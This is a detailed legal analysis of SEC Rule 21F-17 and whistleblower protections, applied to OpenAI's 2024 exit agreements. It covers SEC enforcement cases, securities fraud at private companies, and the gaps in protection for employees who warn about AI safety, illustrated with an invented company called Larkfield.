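David Hansen was a co-founder and the chief information officer of NS8, a private Las Vegas company that sold fraud-detection software. An employee told him that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers, including to investors, and threatened to tell customers and investors himself unless the company fixed the figures. The employee had already sent a tip to the SEC. Hansen suggested that the employee raise the matter with his supervisor or the chief executive. Later Hansen used an administrative account to get into the employee's work computer, and left the computer and its password in the chief executive's office. The chief executive restricted the employee's access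 to one system and fired him that week.

The SEC found that Hansen had broken Rule 21F-17, and he paid a penalty of about $100,000, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Commissioner's Dissent Highlights Challenges In Responding To Whistleblowers* (2022). Peirce dissented in *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen* (2022), arguing that Hansen's actions affected at most what the employee could tell the SEC, "not whether he could communicate" with it. She thought the answer might have been different if the order had stated that Hansen knew about the tip, but it did not. She also worried that a loose reading of "impede" would make it legally risky for companies to restrict access to data, which they routinely do for good security reasons.

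Peirce has the stronger argument on these facts. The employee had already reported, the rule concerns communication with the SEC, and a company has some reason to cut off access for an employee who is threatening to send data to its customers. Still, losing access to records does hinder a whistleblower's report, because a tip with records attached is more useful to an investigator than a bare accusation.

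Her objection is much less useful to a company with a restrictive contract. Two months later she supported the finding against Brink's, and in Peirce (2022), *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, she objected only to the remedy. The settlement required Brink's to tell employees that they could report to any federal, state or local agency. Peirce wrote that the SEC had no authority to require this because Section 21F exists to get information to the SEC. She added that other companies had no duty to copy the wording.

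On that view, the SEC could order OpenAI to tell employees about their right to contact the SEC but could not require it to protect reports to anyone else. Such a notice would do little for employees worried about the safety of AI models. The majority in Brink's answered that the company had volunteered the broader wording as part of a settlement. That is true, but a company negotiating with its regulator may feel pressure to offer such terms.

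### Did the SEC have the power to make the rule?

In all the orders described so far, the company or person settled without a trial. KBR, BlueLinx, Health Net and Brink's neither admitted nor denied the findings, and under a footnote in each of their orders, the findings do not bind anyone else. The orders are reliable evidence of what the SEC thinks but much weaker evidence of what a judge would think, since a company may pay $265,000 just because a lawsuit would cost more.

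A deeper objection to the rule is that Section 21F does not mention contracts. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* argues against the rule, pointing out that the statute's ban on retaliation applies to an "employer", whereas the SEC wrote "no person", and that the verb "impede" does not appear in the statute. The law firm calls the SEC's use of that verb "impossibly broad".

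The SEC relies on a different part of Section 21F, which lets it issue rules that are "necessary or appropriate to implement the provisions of this section" and consistent with the section's purposes. The question is whether that general power authorizes a prohibition that Congress did not write.

A federal court in New York answered this question in 2021, in SEC v. Collector's Coffee. The SEC had accused the company, which ran an online marketplace for collectibles, and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, of defrauding investors. When some investors confronted Kontilai in 2015, the company bought back their shares on condition that they not contact any government body to prompt an investigation. In 2017 it settled with two others on condition that they not initiate communications with the SEC. After learning that investors had talked to the agency anyway, the company and Kontilai sued for breach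 of contract and told other investors about the lawsuit.

The defendants challenged the rule, which no penalized company had done before, according to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule*. In *Report and Recommendation*, the first opinion on the challenge, Gorenstein (2021) called their argument against the rule "hopelessly unclear". Gabriel Gorenstein, a magistrate judge advising the district judge, merely assumed that the SEC had made the rule properly, because the defendants had offered no real argument that it hadn't.

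On July 21, 2021, the district judge, Victor Marrero, rejected the defendants' argument that Section 21F protected only employees and that a rule protecting investors therefore exceeded it. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* quotes his reasoning. He reasoned that the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information, and that only some of its protections, such as the one against retaliation, are specific to employees. He also rejected a First Amendment claim, because nobody has a free-speech right to enforce an illegal contract term in court.

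In November 2021, Judge Marrero held the defendants liable in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*. He relied on two undisputed facts. The agreements expressly barred investors from communicating with the SEC, and the defendants had sued to enforce them and advertised the lawsuit to discourage others. Arnold & Porter's *In Case of First Impression, Federal Court Rules that Whistleblower Protections Extend* (2022) describes the decision as the first federal ruling to apply Rule 21F-17 to agreements with outside investors.

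The decision helps the SEC, but it does little to settle the KBR theory. Kontilai's agreements explicitly barred contact with government agencies, and he went to court to enforce them, so Marrero did not have to decide whether a general confidentiality clause breaks the rule when nobody enforces it. A decision by one trial judge also does not bind other judges.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading for themselves. A company like OpenAI is therefore better placed to challenge the rule than Kontilai was, since it could ask a court to decide, without deferring to the SEC, whether Section 21F permits a rule about contracts.

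The opening for a challenge may still be narrow. In Loper Bright, the Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, and mentioned "appropriate", which Section 21F uses, as the sort of word that does so. Marrero's reasoning, in the passages that Kramer Levin quotes, also rests on the statute's definition and purpose, not on deference to the SEC. The mismatch between "employer" and "no person", the core of the Allen Matkins objection, would help OpenAI little in a case about its own employees. OpenAI would have to argue that even an employer may restrict what its staff tell the SEC, so long as it doesn't retaliate against them.

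The rule would probably survive a court challenge, but the SEC's practice of finding violations in contract wording that was never enforced is more vulnerable. That practice depends on how the agency reads "action to impede", and Gorenstein noted that courts owe no deference to a position an agency takes in litigation. The judge would have to decide from the text of the rule.

### How strong are the four allegations?

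If OpenAI's contracts read as Kohn's letter describes them, the SEC's best case is against the prior-consent clause. KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's all support that case, and Peirce agreed with the finding in Brink's. Kohn alleged that employees needed permission to disclose confidential information "to federal authorities". If the contracts used words like those, they would be worse than KBR's statement, which did not mention the government, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it never meant the clause to cover reports to regulators. If Kohn was only describing the effect of a ban on disclosure to third parties, the allegation is still strong, but it depends on the KBR theory that a contract's wording is enough to violate the rule.

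The allegation about award waivers would be nearly as strong before the SEC but noticeably weaker before a judge. The SEC has repeatedly condemned such waivers, even in contracts that expressly allowed employees to report to the agency. But a court that read "impede" as narrowly as Peirce did in Hansen might conclude that giving up an award doesn't stop a whistleblower from communicating with the SEC. The allegation would also fail if the waiver covered only money from OpenAI.

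J.P. Morgan is a useful but imperfect precedent for the secrecy of the agreements themselves, because its clients had to keep quiet about the underlying facts of their accounts as well as the settlement. An OpenAI employee who had to conceal only the terms of a contract could still report fraud, but could not report that the contract itself breached Rule 21F-17. In principle, that restriction is enough to violate the rule, because a breach of the rule is itself a securities law violation. But the harm is narrower than in J.P. Morgan, and the allegation would fail if the contract let employees show it to a regulator without the regulator asking first.

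Of the letter's objections, the one to the non-disparagement clauses has the weakest support. Kohn cites Brink's, but the paragraphs he points to concern confidential information, and the order does not mention disparagement. He could have cited better authority, since Davis Polk list non-disparagement clauses among the provisions over which the SEC has brought cases since 2015. But a missing exemption for the SEC matters only if the clause would otherwise cover what an employee tells it. A promise not to disparage OpenAI to "any third party" would cover a confidential tip to the SEC, while the SEC would have little basis to object to a promise not to criticise the company in public, which would not.

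## Does securities law apply to a company whose shares are not publicly traded?

The SEC has authority over companies whose shares are not publicly traded, and the case against OpenAI's contracts depends on that authority. A private company does not have to publish its accounts, but it may not lie to the people who buy its shares, and Rule 21F-17 applies to it just as it applies to a listed company. In September 2023, nine months before the June complaint, the SEC penalized a private company with 236 employees over its separation agreements.

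Securities law applies to private companies, though they don't have to file the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. People understandably assume the law doesn't cover private companies, since most of them know the SEC through those reports.

### What only public companies must do

Verity Winship's *Private Company Fraud* (2020) defines a private company as one with no publicly traded stock and no duty to file regular reports with the SEC. A company takes on that duty if it lists its shares on an exchange or registers a public offering. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company can also take on the duty once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either at least 2,000 holders or at least 500 who are not accredited investors.

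Fewer growing companies cross those thresholds than the numbers suggest, because a company may exclude from the count anyone who got shares through an employee compensation plan. Congress added that exclusion in 2012, in the same law that raised the thresholds. A start-up can now pay thousands of staff in equity and remain private. When Winship wrote in 2020, private companies worth more than $100 billion were still a prospect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported on December 1, 2026, that OpenAI, still private, was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

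A public company must file an annual report with audited accounts and a shorter report each quarter. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the financial information in them. It must also report certain events as they happen, often within four business days. These include an acquisition, a change of auditor and the departure of a director or top executive. The SEC puts these reports online as soon as the company files them.

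A private company does not have to publish any of these reports. Its investors may insist on an audit, but the company can keep the results private. OpenAI did not have to file anything with the SEC when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, whereas a listed company would have had to report the departure within days.

OpenAI may soon take on these duties. In June 2026, it sent the SEC confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and by December it was planning to list in the first half of 2027. But it was private during the events of 2024, so the complaint depends on the law that covers private companies.

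### The bans on fraud

The main ban on securities fraud, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, works together with the SEC's Rule 10b-5 to forbid deception in connection with buying or selling a security. An early version of the bill covered only securities registered on a national exchange. Before passing it, Congress added the words "any security not so registered", which leaves little room to argue that private companies are exempt.

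The SEC was equally brief when it wrote Rule 10b-5. Winship quotes an agency lawyer who recalled that the commissioners passed the draft around and approved it, and that the only comment came from one who said, "we are against fraud, aren't we?"

Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 similarly bans fraud in the offer or sale of "any securities". Only the SEC can enforce it, while investors who lose money can sue under Section 10(b). Parts of Section 17(a) make the SEC's case easier to prove because they do not require it to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

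If a private AI company overstates its revenue and then sells shares to a venture fund, the fund can sue and the SEC can bring a case, just as they could if the company were listed. An employee who knows the real figures has a possible securities violation to report, and Rule 21F-17 protects such reports.

Well before the OpenAI complaint, the SEC told Silicon Valley that the fraud laws apply to private companies. Mary Jo White, then its chair, said at Stanford in 2016 that it was "axiomatic" that private share sales must be free from fraud. Two years later the agency charged the blood-testing company Theranos, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president with raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors. The company had allegedly claimed that it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, a year when its operations brought in little more than $100,000. In the SEC's *Theranos,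 CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), an enforcement chief warned that there is no exemption from the fraud laws "simply because a company is non-public". Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Cases like that one are rare. Winship counts four SEC fraud cases against Silicon Valley start-ups and "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, in fiscal years 2016 through 2019. The United States had 238 unicorns by September 2020. The count may be low because large start-ups seldom lie to investors, or because the SEC rarely finds out when they do.

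Winship worries about the second possibility. At a public company, the SEC can compare what executives say with years of filings, and a sudden fall in the share price may alert it to trouble. Shareholder class actions can reveal more information. Investigators of a private company lack most of these sources, so Winship proposes stronger protections and larger rewards for whistleblowers at private companies.

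Winship's example is Lucent Polymers, a private plastics maker in Indiana. Its technical director wrote in an internal email that "a level of dishonesty" was troubling him, and admitted he was part of it. The SEC quoted the email in 2019, when it sued two former executives for fraud, but by then the company had been sold twice. If Winship is right about how little the SEC can see from outside, a contract that keeps someone like him quiet does more damage at a private company than at a listed one.

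### The Monolith Resources case

Monolith Resources, a clean-technology company in Lincoln, Nebraska, produces hydrogen and carbon products. From February 2020 to early March 2023, it used separation agreements containing two provisions with opposing effects.

The agreement, which twenty-two people signed, included a carve-out stating that nothing in it was "intended to limit in any way" the employee's right to file a charge or claim with a government agency. Another clause, reproduced in JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*, let former employees take part in an agency's case but barred them from recovering "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" that the agency awarded.

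The SEC treated the second provision as an award waiver and found that it violated Rule 21F-17, for the same reason as in the BlueLinx and Health Net cases. As in those cases, the agency knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the agreement, and of no attempt by Monolith to enforce it. The charges concerned only the agreements, and the SEC did not accuse Monolith of misleading its investors.

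Monolith rewrote the agreement after SEC staff contacted the company. Troutman Pepper's *SEC Charges Privately Held Monolith Resources for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rules* (2023) dates the contact to April 2023, while CFO Dive dates the revision to April, but both put the contact first. The new version stated that nothing would "bar or impede" an employee from receiving a government award for whistleblowing. Monolith also wrote to the former employees who had signed the old version to say that it did not limit their ability to obtain an award.

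On September 8, 2023, the SEC (2023) announced a settlement in which Monolith agreed to pay $225,000 and to commit no further violations of the rule. The agency took the notices and other corrections into account when it set the penalty. Monolith neither admitted nor denied the findings. Jason Burt, who ran the SEC's Denver office, used the announcement to address other employers:

> "Both private and public companies must understand that they cannot take actions"

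that discourage employees in any way from talking to SEC staff about possible violations, he said, and he applied the same warning to separation agreements.

Corporate lawyers noticed that the SEC's Monolith case was against a private company, and the law firm Willkie wrote that earlier cases under the rule had been against publicly traded ones. That was broadly true of cases about employment contracts, but the SEC had already used the rule against David Hansen of NS8, a private company, and in the Collector's Coffee lawsuit. Both cases grew out of alleged fraud on investors, whereas the only alleged violation in Monolith was in the company's agreements with employees.

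Another law firm, Wiley, thought this showed an aggressive agency. In *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023), it warned that the SEC would now pursue private companies even if they were not directly involved in selling securities. Wiley described the agency's claim fairly, but the claim is reasonable because an employee of a small private supplier may learn that a listed customer is faking its sales. The SEC would want to hear about that whether or not the supplier had ever issued shares.

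Wiley's concern matters less for OpenAI, which has sold equity to investors and given it to staff, so its employees could have violations by the company to report. If OpenAI fought a case under the rule, it would do better to dispute the SEC's reading of "impede" than to rely on being a private company.

### How similar is OpenAI's case?

Monolith is a helpful precedent for Kohn because it involved a private technology company, a separation agreement and a waiver of monetary whistleblower awards, though the details match OpenAI's case less well. For OpenAI's terms, the table uses the exit release that Vox published, since the agreements attached to the June complaint remain secret. The staff figure comes from Silicon UK's *US SEC Investigates If OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, which reported that 743 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign when the board dismissed Altman.

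| | Monolith | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 236 employees | 770 employees in November 2023 |
| People who signed | 22 | Unknown; an outside estimate is more than 500 former employees |
| Permission to report | Employees could file a charge or claim with any agency | Employees could file charges, give information and assist investigations |
| Money they gave up | Individual relief that an agency awarded | Recovery on claims that others brought for them, and further recovery "from OpenAI" |
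| First known corrections | After SEC staff made contact | In May 2024, before the June complaint |
| What the company corrected | The award waiver | The non-disparagement terms |
| Outcome | $225,000 penalty, no admission | No known SEC action over the contracts |

The number of signatories is the least certain entry. The estimate for OpenAI, from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, may include people who left without signing anything. If the problem was in the confidentiality agreements that new employees signed, many more people would be affected.

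More signatories would not necessarily mean a proportionately larger penalty. Monolith paid about $10,200 for each person who signed. CBRE, the property firm that the SEC penalized eleven days later, paid $375,000 after 884 employees signed its agreement in 2021 and 2022, or about $420 each. For 500 signatories, OpenAI would pay roughly $212,000 at CBRE's rate and about $5.1 million at Monolith's. These rates differ too much for either case to be of much use in estimating the fine for each agreement that Kohn asked for.

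The clauses about money are harder to compare. The SEC read Monolith's waiver as covering whistleblower awards, although the waiver did not mention them and a lawyer could have argued that "money damages" meant compensation for the employee's own injuries. That reading should worry OpenAI, because its published release is ambiguous in much the same way. But Monolith's waiver covered relief awarded by an agency, which describes an SEC award better than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI would therefore have a better argument than Monolith had, unless the unpublished agreements contain the plainer waiver that Kohn alleged.

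OpenAI's release also gave wider permission to report than Monolith's did, but in the SEC's view such permission does not excuse a clause waiving whistleblower awards.

The timing of the corrections seems to favour OpenAI, though it acted only after Vox had published the terms. It began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement terms before the whistleblowers went to the SEC, while Monolith changed nothing until the agency contacted it. But the two companies corrected different problems: Monolith told former employees specifically that they could accept a government award, which none of the OpenAI emails quoted online did. OpenAI may have sent other, unpublished notices, and nobody outside knows whether SEC staff had asked about its contracts when it began the releases.

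SEC staff had certainly contacted OpenAI about something else.

### The inquiry into OpenAI's investors

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. It did not say what he had been less than candid about. He returned within days, under a deal that replaced most of the board.

The SEC subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023. The Wall Street Journal revealed the subpoena in February 2024 and reported that the agency was examining Altman's internal communications to find out whether the company had misled its investors. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, which summarises the Journal's article, officials in New York were running the investigation. They had sought records from current and former OpenAI officials and directors and asked some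 senior people to preserve documents.

The laws against misleading investors apply in private markets too, and OpenAI had raised money from outside investors, as TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors* pointed out. While the inquiry was under way, OpenAI was also pitching investors on a tender offer, a deal in which they buy shares from existing holders, that valued the company at more than $80 billion.

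The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour with its members, which is different from lying to investors. But a regulator who hears that a chief executive has misled his directors has good reason to ask what he told investors. Some of the Journal's sources called the inquiry a predictable response to the board's statement. One said the SEC had not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading.

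Altman agreed to an internal investigation as a condition of getting his job back, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). OpenAI published a summary of the investigation on March 8, 2024. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) quotes the summary's conclusion that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, finances or "its statements to investors, customers, or business partners." The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust but did not include the cause of that loss.

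This is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, since the investigators interviewed members of the old board. But the investigators were looking into why the directors had acted. The SEC could still have found a false statement in what OpenAI told investors, even if the directors had no complaint about it. OpenAI also chose what to publish.

No outcome of the SEC's inquiry appears to have become public. The agency often ends investigations without accusing anyone, according to a passage from the Journal's article that OODA Loop reproduces. It may have dropped this inquiry or never formally closed it.

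The SEC's inquiry concerned what investors had heard, not employment agreements. The subpoena came five months before Vox reported on OpenAI's exit terms and six months before the June complaint. News reports that the SEC was "investigating OpenAI" in early 2024 are therefore no evidence that it took up the whistleblowers' complaint.

The two matters could still have affected each other. In early 2024 the SEC was seeking information from people who had worked at OpenAI, some of whom may have signed the exit release, which required signers to tell the company about formal demands from government agencies. Nobody has publicly said that the contracts kept them from speaking to investigators, but the investigation shows that the SEC had a practical interest in what OpenAI's staff knew.

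### What fraud at a private AI company looks like

The SEC has since brought cases involving private AI companies. On June 11, 2024, in the same month as the OpenAI complaint, it charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, which claimed to use AI to help employers find candidates from underrepresented groups.

According to the SEC (2024), Raz raised at least $21 million by telling investors that Joonko had more than 100 customers, over $1 million in revenue and more than 100,000 active job candidates. She allegedly supported these claims with invented testimonials. When one investor became suspicious, she allegedly supplied falsified bank statements and forged contracts, then confessed in mid-2023 when the investor confronted her. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges.

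Very little of this case depends on AI. A company selling office furniture could have told the same lies about its customers and revenue, and the SEC's enforcement director called it "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, a memo by Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues at the law firm Orrick, describes the case as extending the SEC's campaign against AI fraud to private markets. The SEC had charged Theranos, another private company, under the same kind of law six years earlier.

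In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, under Section 17(a), Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. Saniger had told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on retailers' websites without human involvement. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that contract workers entered many of the orders by hand, that the app could not use AI to complete purchases and that Saniger knew this. He raised more than $42 million between 2019 and 2022.

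In both cases, the alleged offence was a false statement of fact that helped to sell shares. The SEC did not have to decide whether Joonko's software was fair to job applicants or whether Nate's app was any good. A large AI developer could commit the same offence by telling investors that a model had passed a test it had failed, if the result was important enough to affect their decision to invest.

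Neither Joonko nor Nate had to file public reports in which the SEC could have spotted an error. A suspicious investor exposed Joonko. Nate failed after a news story questioned its technology, according to Holland & Knight (2025), and the government's cases came later. The contract workers who typed in Nate's orders were best placed to report the problem. Rule 21F-17 would have covered them even though they were not employees, and a confidentiality clause that stopped them from telling the SEC about their work would have been open to the same objection as Monolith's.

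## Which concerns and which employees does securities law leave unprotected?

Nate's contract workers could have reported a lie told to investors, but many of the AI company employees who spoke up in June 2024 were worried about the dangers of AI. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "right to warn" letter, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

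Securities law is narrower still. It can fail employees because of what they report, whom they tell or whether their company's shares trade publicly.

### A dangerous model is not a securities violation

No securities statute requires a company to make its products safe. An AI developer does not break the securities laws merely by releasing a model without checking whether it could help someone build a weapon. Rule 21F-17 therefore does not cover an engineer who writes to the SEC only to say that the model is dangerous, and the SEC could not order the company to withdraw the model.

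A contract that keeps an engineer quiet about safety might still break SEC Rule 21F-17 if its wording would also keep a colleague from reporting fraud. But correcting the contract might not help the engineer, because the company could comply fully with the rule by allowing reports to the SEC about securities violations and still forbid all other disclosures, including hers about safety.

Safety becomes a securities matter when a company deceives investors about it. To bring a fraud case, the SEC has to show that someone made a false or misleading statement in connection with a sale of securities, that the statement mattered to investors, and that the speaker was at fault.

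Silence is usually lawful, especially at a private company, which has no regular reports to file. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (April 2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with untrue statements. But a half-truth can violate it. For example, "Our model passed every safety test we ran" would be misleading if the company had cancelled the tests it expected the model to fail.

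A statement is easiest to prove false when someone can check it against a record. Judges tend to dismiss statements like "we take safety seriously" as sales talk too vague to deceive anyone. If a company promises to run a test next year and later drops the plan, the SEC would need further evidence to show that the promise was a lie, such as evidence that the speaker never meant to keep it or knew of something that made it unrealistic.

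The information must also be material. Under the standard the Supreme Court set in 1976, this means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A skipped test could meet that standard if it exposed the company to lawsuits or put a large contract at risk. But materiality is a poor measure of danger, because an investor might not care much about failures that would mostly hurt third parties who could never recover damages, and some investors would prefer the earlier launch.

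How much fault the SEC must prove depends on the provision. Under Rule 10b-5, it must prove that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless. The Supreme Court decided in *Aaron v. SEC* in 1980 that carelessness is enough under parts of Section 17(a). A chief executive who repeated a testing claim without asking whether it was true could be liable under those parts even if he believed it.

An employee doesn't have to prove any of this before contacting the SEC, and protection against retaliation requires only a reasonable belief that there may be a violation. Someone who has seen both the investor presentation and the empty test log probably has grounds for that belief.

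### Reports to anyone other than the SEC

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with SEC staff, so it does not cover reports to a company's own directors or to a newspaper. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 over a lack of candour with its members, but a contract that stopped staff from telling those directors what they knew would not have breached the rule unless it also restricted contact with the SEC.

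Other laws protect reports to other agencies, each within its own field. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has a rule much like the SEC's. Employees can complain about discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and about workplace hazards to the Labor Department. California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of almost any law to a government agency.

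Some laws protect warnings about danger without requiring anyone to show that the danger is illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) cites three examples. Federal employees may disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", railway workers may report a hazardous condition, and an Illinois statute uses wording close to that of the federal employees' law. Lawmakers could draw on these laws to protect warnings about AI safety.

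Staff at an AI developer may already have a similar right if the company works for the government. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. The employee must report to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general, a member of Congress or a company official responsible for investigating misconduct. The requirement that the danger be specific might exclude a forecast that some future system could escape human control, though a model that gives working instructions for a pathogen would seem to qualify.

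In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection from retaliation since August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

Whistleblower laws rarely protect disclosures to journalists. American labour law protects some public statements about pay and working conditions, but not a warning that a model could help a terrorist, because that does not concern working conditions.

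### Protection against retaliation

A lawful contract does not stop an employer from firing the person who signed it. Two federal statutes forbid retaliation against people who report securities violations, but both leave many AI employees unprotected.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects whistleblowers only if they have told the SEC. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a property company, from 2010 to 2014. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, the company fired him after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, but he sued under Dodd-Frank and won in the lower courts.

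On February 21, 2018, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Somers because he had given the Commission no information and so did not meet Section 21F's definition of a whistleblower. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision* (2018) quotes the definition, which requires information "relating to a violation of the securities laws to the Commission". His lawyers had a reasonable argument, since Section 21F bans retaliation against whistleblowers for three kinds of lawful act, and one of them is making disclosures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects, which include reports to a manager. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that the Court rejected a broader reading that would have protected people who report only inside their organizations.

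The definition of a whistleblower does not require the employer to be publicly listed, so it can cover staff at private companies. If an OpenAI employee reports a possible fraud to the SEC and the company fires her for it, she can sue to get her job back and recover twice her lost pay. She must have made the report before the retaliation, and since 2020 the SEC has required it to be in writing. Reporting anonymously makes the claim harder to prove, because she must show that the company fired her over a report it may not have known she made.

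Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) predicted that the ruling might encourage employees to skip internal reporting and go straight to the SEC. That would be a problem for safety work, because a colleague can usually fix a skipped test fastest. An employee at a private developer who reports internally first gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but Dodd-Frank does not protect her if the company fires her before she goes to the SEC.

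The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect internal reports. Section 806, as reproduced by Mondaq, a publisher of legal briefings, bars any public company and any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent of such company" from retaliating against an employee for whistleblowing. Employees may report suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of an SEC rule. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to investigate. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes that people like Somers can still use this law if they complain to the Labor Department in time. The deadline is 180 days, and Somers had missed it.

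The Supreme Court held in 2014, in *Lawson v. FMR*, that Section 806's mention of contractors can extend its protection to people who work for private firms. The employees in that case worked for private companies that ran the Fidelity mutual funds. Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) explains that mutual funds usually have no staff of their own, so a law that covered only public companies' direct employees would have missed almost the whole industry. The justices also considered Enron, the energy company whose collapse led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, where fear of retaliation had kept employees of outside contractors from speaking up. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "A contractor may not retaliate against its own employee", as quoted in *SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company's private contractors* (Hamilton and Waltemath, 2014).

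Justice Sonia Sotomayor led a three-justice dissent, according to Willamette Law Online's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). She objected that the majority's reading would let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a publicly traded pet shop.

An OpenAI employee might try to use *Lawson*, because OpenAI is arguably a contractor of Microsoft, a listed company to which it supplies technology. The argument is probably too weak to rely on. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research*, also in 2014, a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by a man who said his private employer was overbilling a listed client. The judge read *Lawson* as covering fraud by or for the public company, not every kind of wrongdoing at a firm that does business with one. If OpenAI deceived its own investors, it would not be acting as Microsoft's contractor. An employee who found that Microsoft was misleading its shareholders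 about OpenAI's models, with OpenAI's help, would have a better claim.

### What staff at a private AI developer are left with

State law is often the best substitute for securities law when an employee wants to raise a problem with her manager. California's Labor Code covers internal reports of legal violations at private companies, including false statements to investors. Until recently, it gave little protection to employees worried about dangers that broke no law, but newer state laws on AI partly fill that gap.

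Where securities law does not protect an employee, she depends on the company's own policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI's policy as general, with few details about the protection it offers. Complaints go through the legal team, which would also defend the company in any dispute that followed. Most staff are employed at will, so OpenAI can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a dismissal could cost them large future payouts. Even so, OpenAI was ahead of most of its rivals in publishing its policy. When Anthropic published its own, AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, reported that only OpenAI had already published one. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published fragments or nothing.

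Federal securities law may not have protected a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired her within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if she raised her objections only inside the company, she would have had no federal claim for securities whistleblowing, even if OpenAI fired her in retaliation. Dodd-Frank does not protect employees who report only internally, and Section 806 did not apply because OpenAI was private.

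### Three invented disclosures

Noor is an engineer at Larkfield AI, an invented private company. Larkfield planned to test whether its new model could help make biological weapons, though no law required the test, but skipped it to meet a launch date.

Noor tells the SEC only that Larkfield skipped the test. Rule 21F-17 protects reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, but hers does not describe one, because Larkfield had told investors nothing about the test and so had not deceived them. She cannot win an award, and if Larkfield fires her, Dodd-Frank is unlikely to help. Listing Larkfield on a stock exchange would not change this, because Section 806 also requires her to believe that the company has committed a type of fraud named in that section or broken an SEC rule.

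Now suppose that Larkfield's chief executive told a venture fund that the model had passed the skipped test, and the fund then bought $50 million of shares. His statement was specific and false. It could easily have mattered to the fund, since the model is Larkfield's main product and customers may refuse to buy it untested. If the chief executive knew the test had been cancelled, Larkfield may have committed fraud. If he didn't check, the SEC might still have a case under Section 17(a).

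The danger to the public is exactly the same as before, but Noor's legal position is much better. How much better depends on whom she tells:

| Recipient | Rule 21F-17 protects the communication | Dodd-Frank bars retaliation | Section 806 would bar retaliation if Larkfield were listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SEC, in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her manager | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| A member of Congress | No | Not by itself | Yes |
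| A state attorney general | No | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No | No |

Noor is safest if she writes to the SEC before talking to her manager. She could also qualify for an award if the penalties were large enough.

**A warning to a journalist.** Finally, Noor tells a reporter that models like Larkfield's could cause a catastrophe within a few years. Her warning isn't about a securities violation, and neither statute protects disclosures to reporters. Larkfield can fire her, and it can probably sue her if she revealed confidential information.

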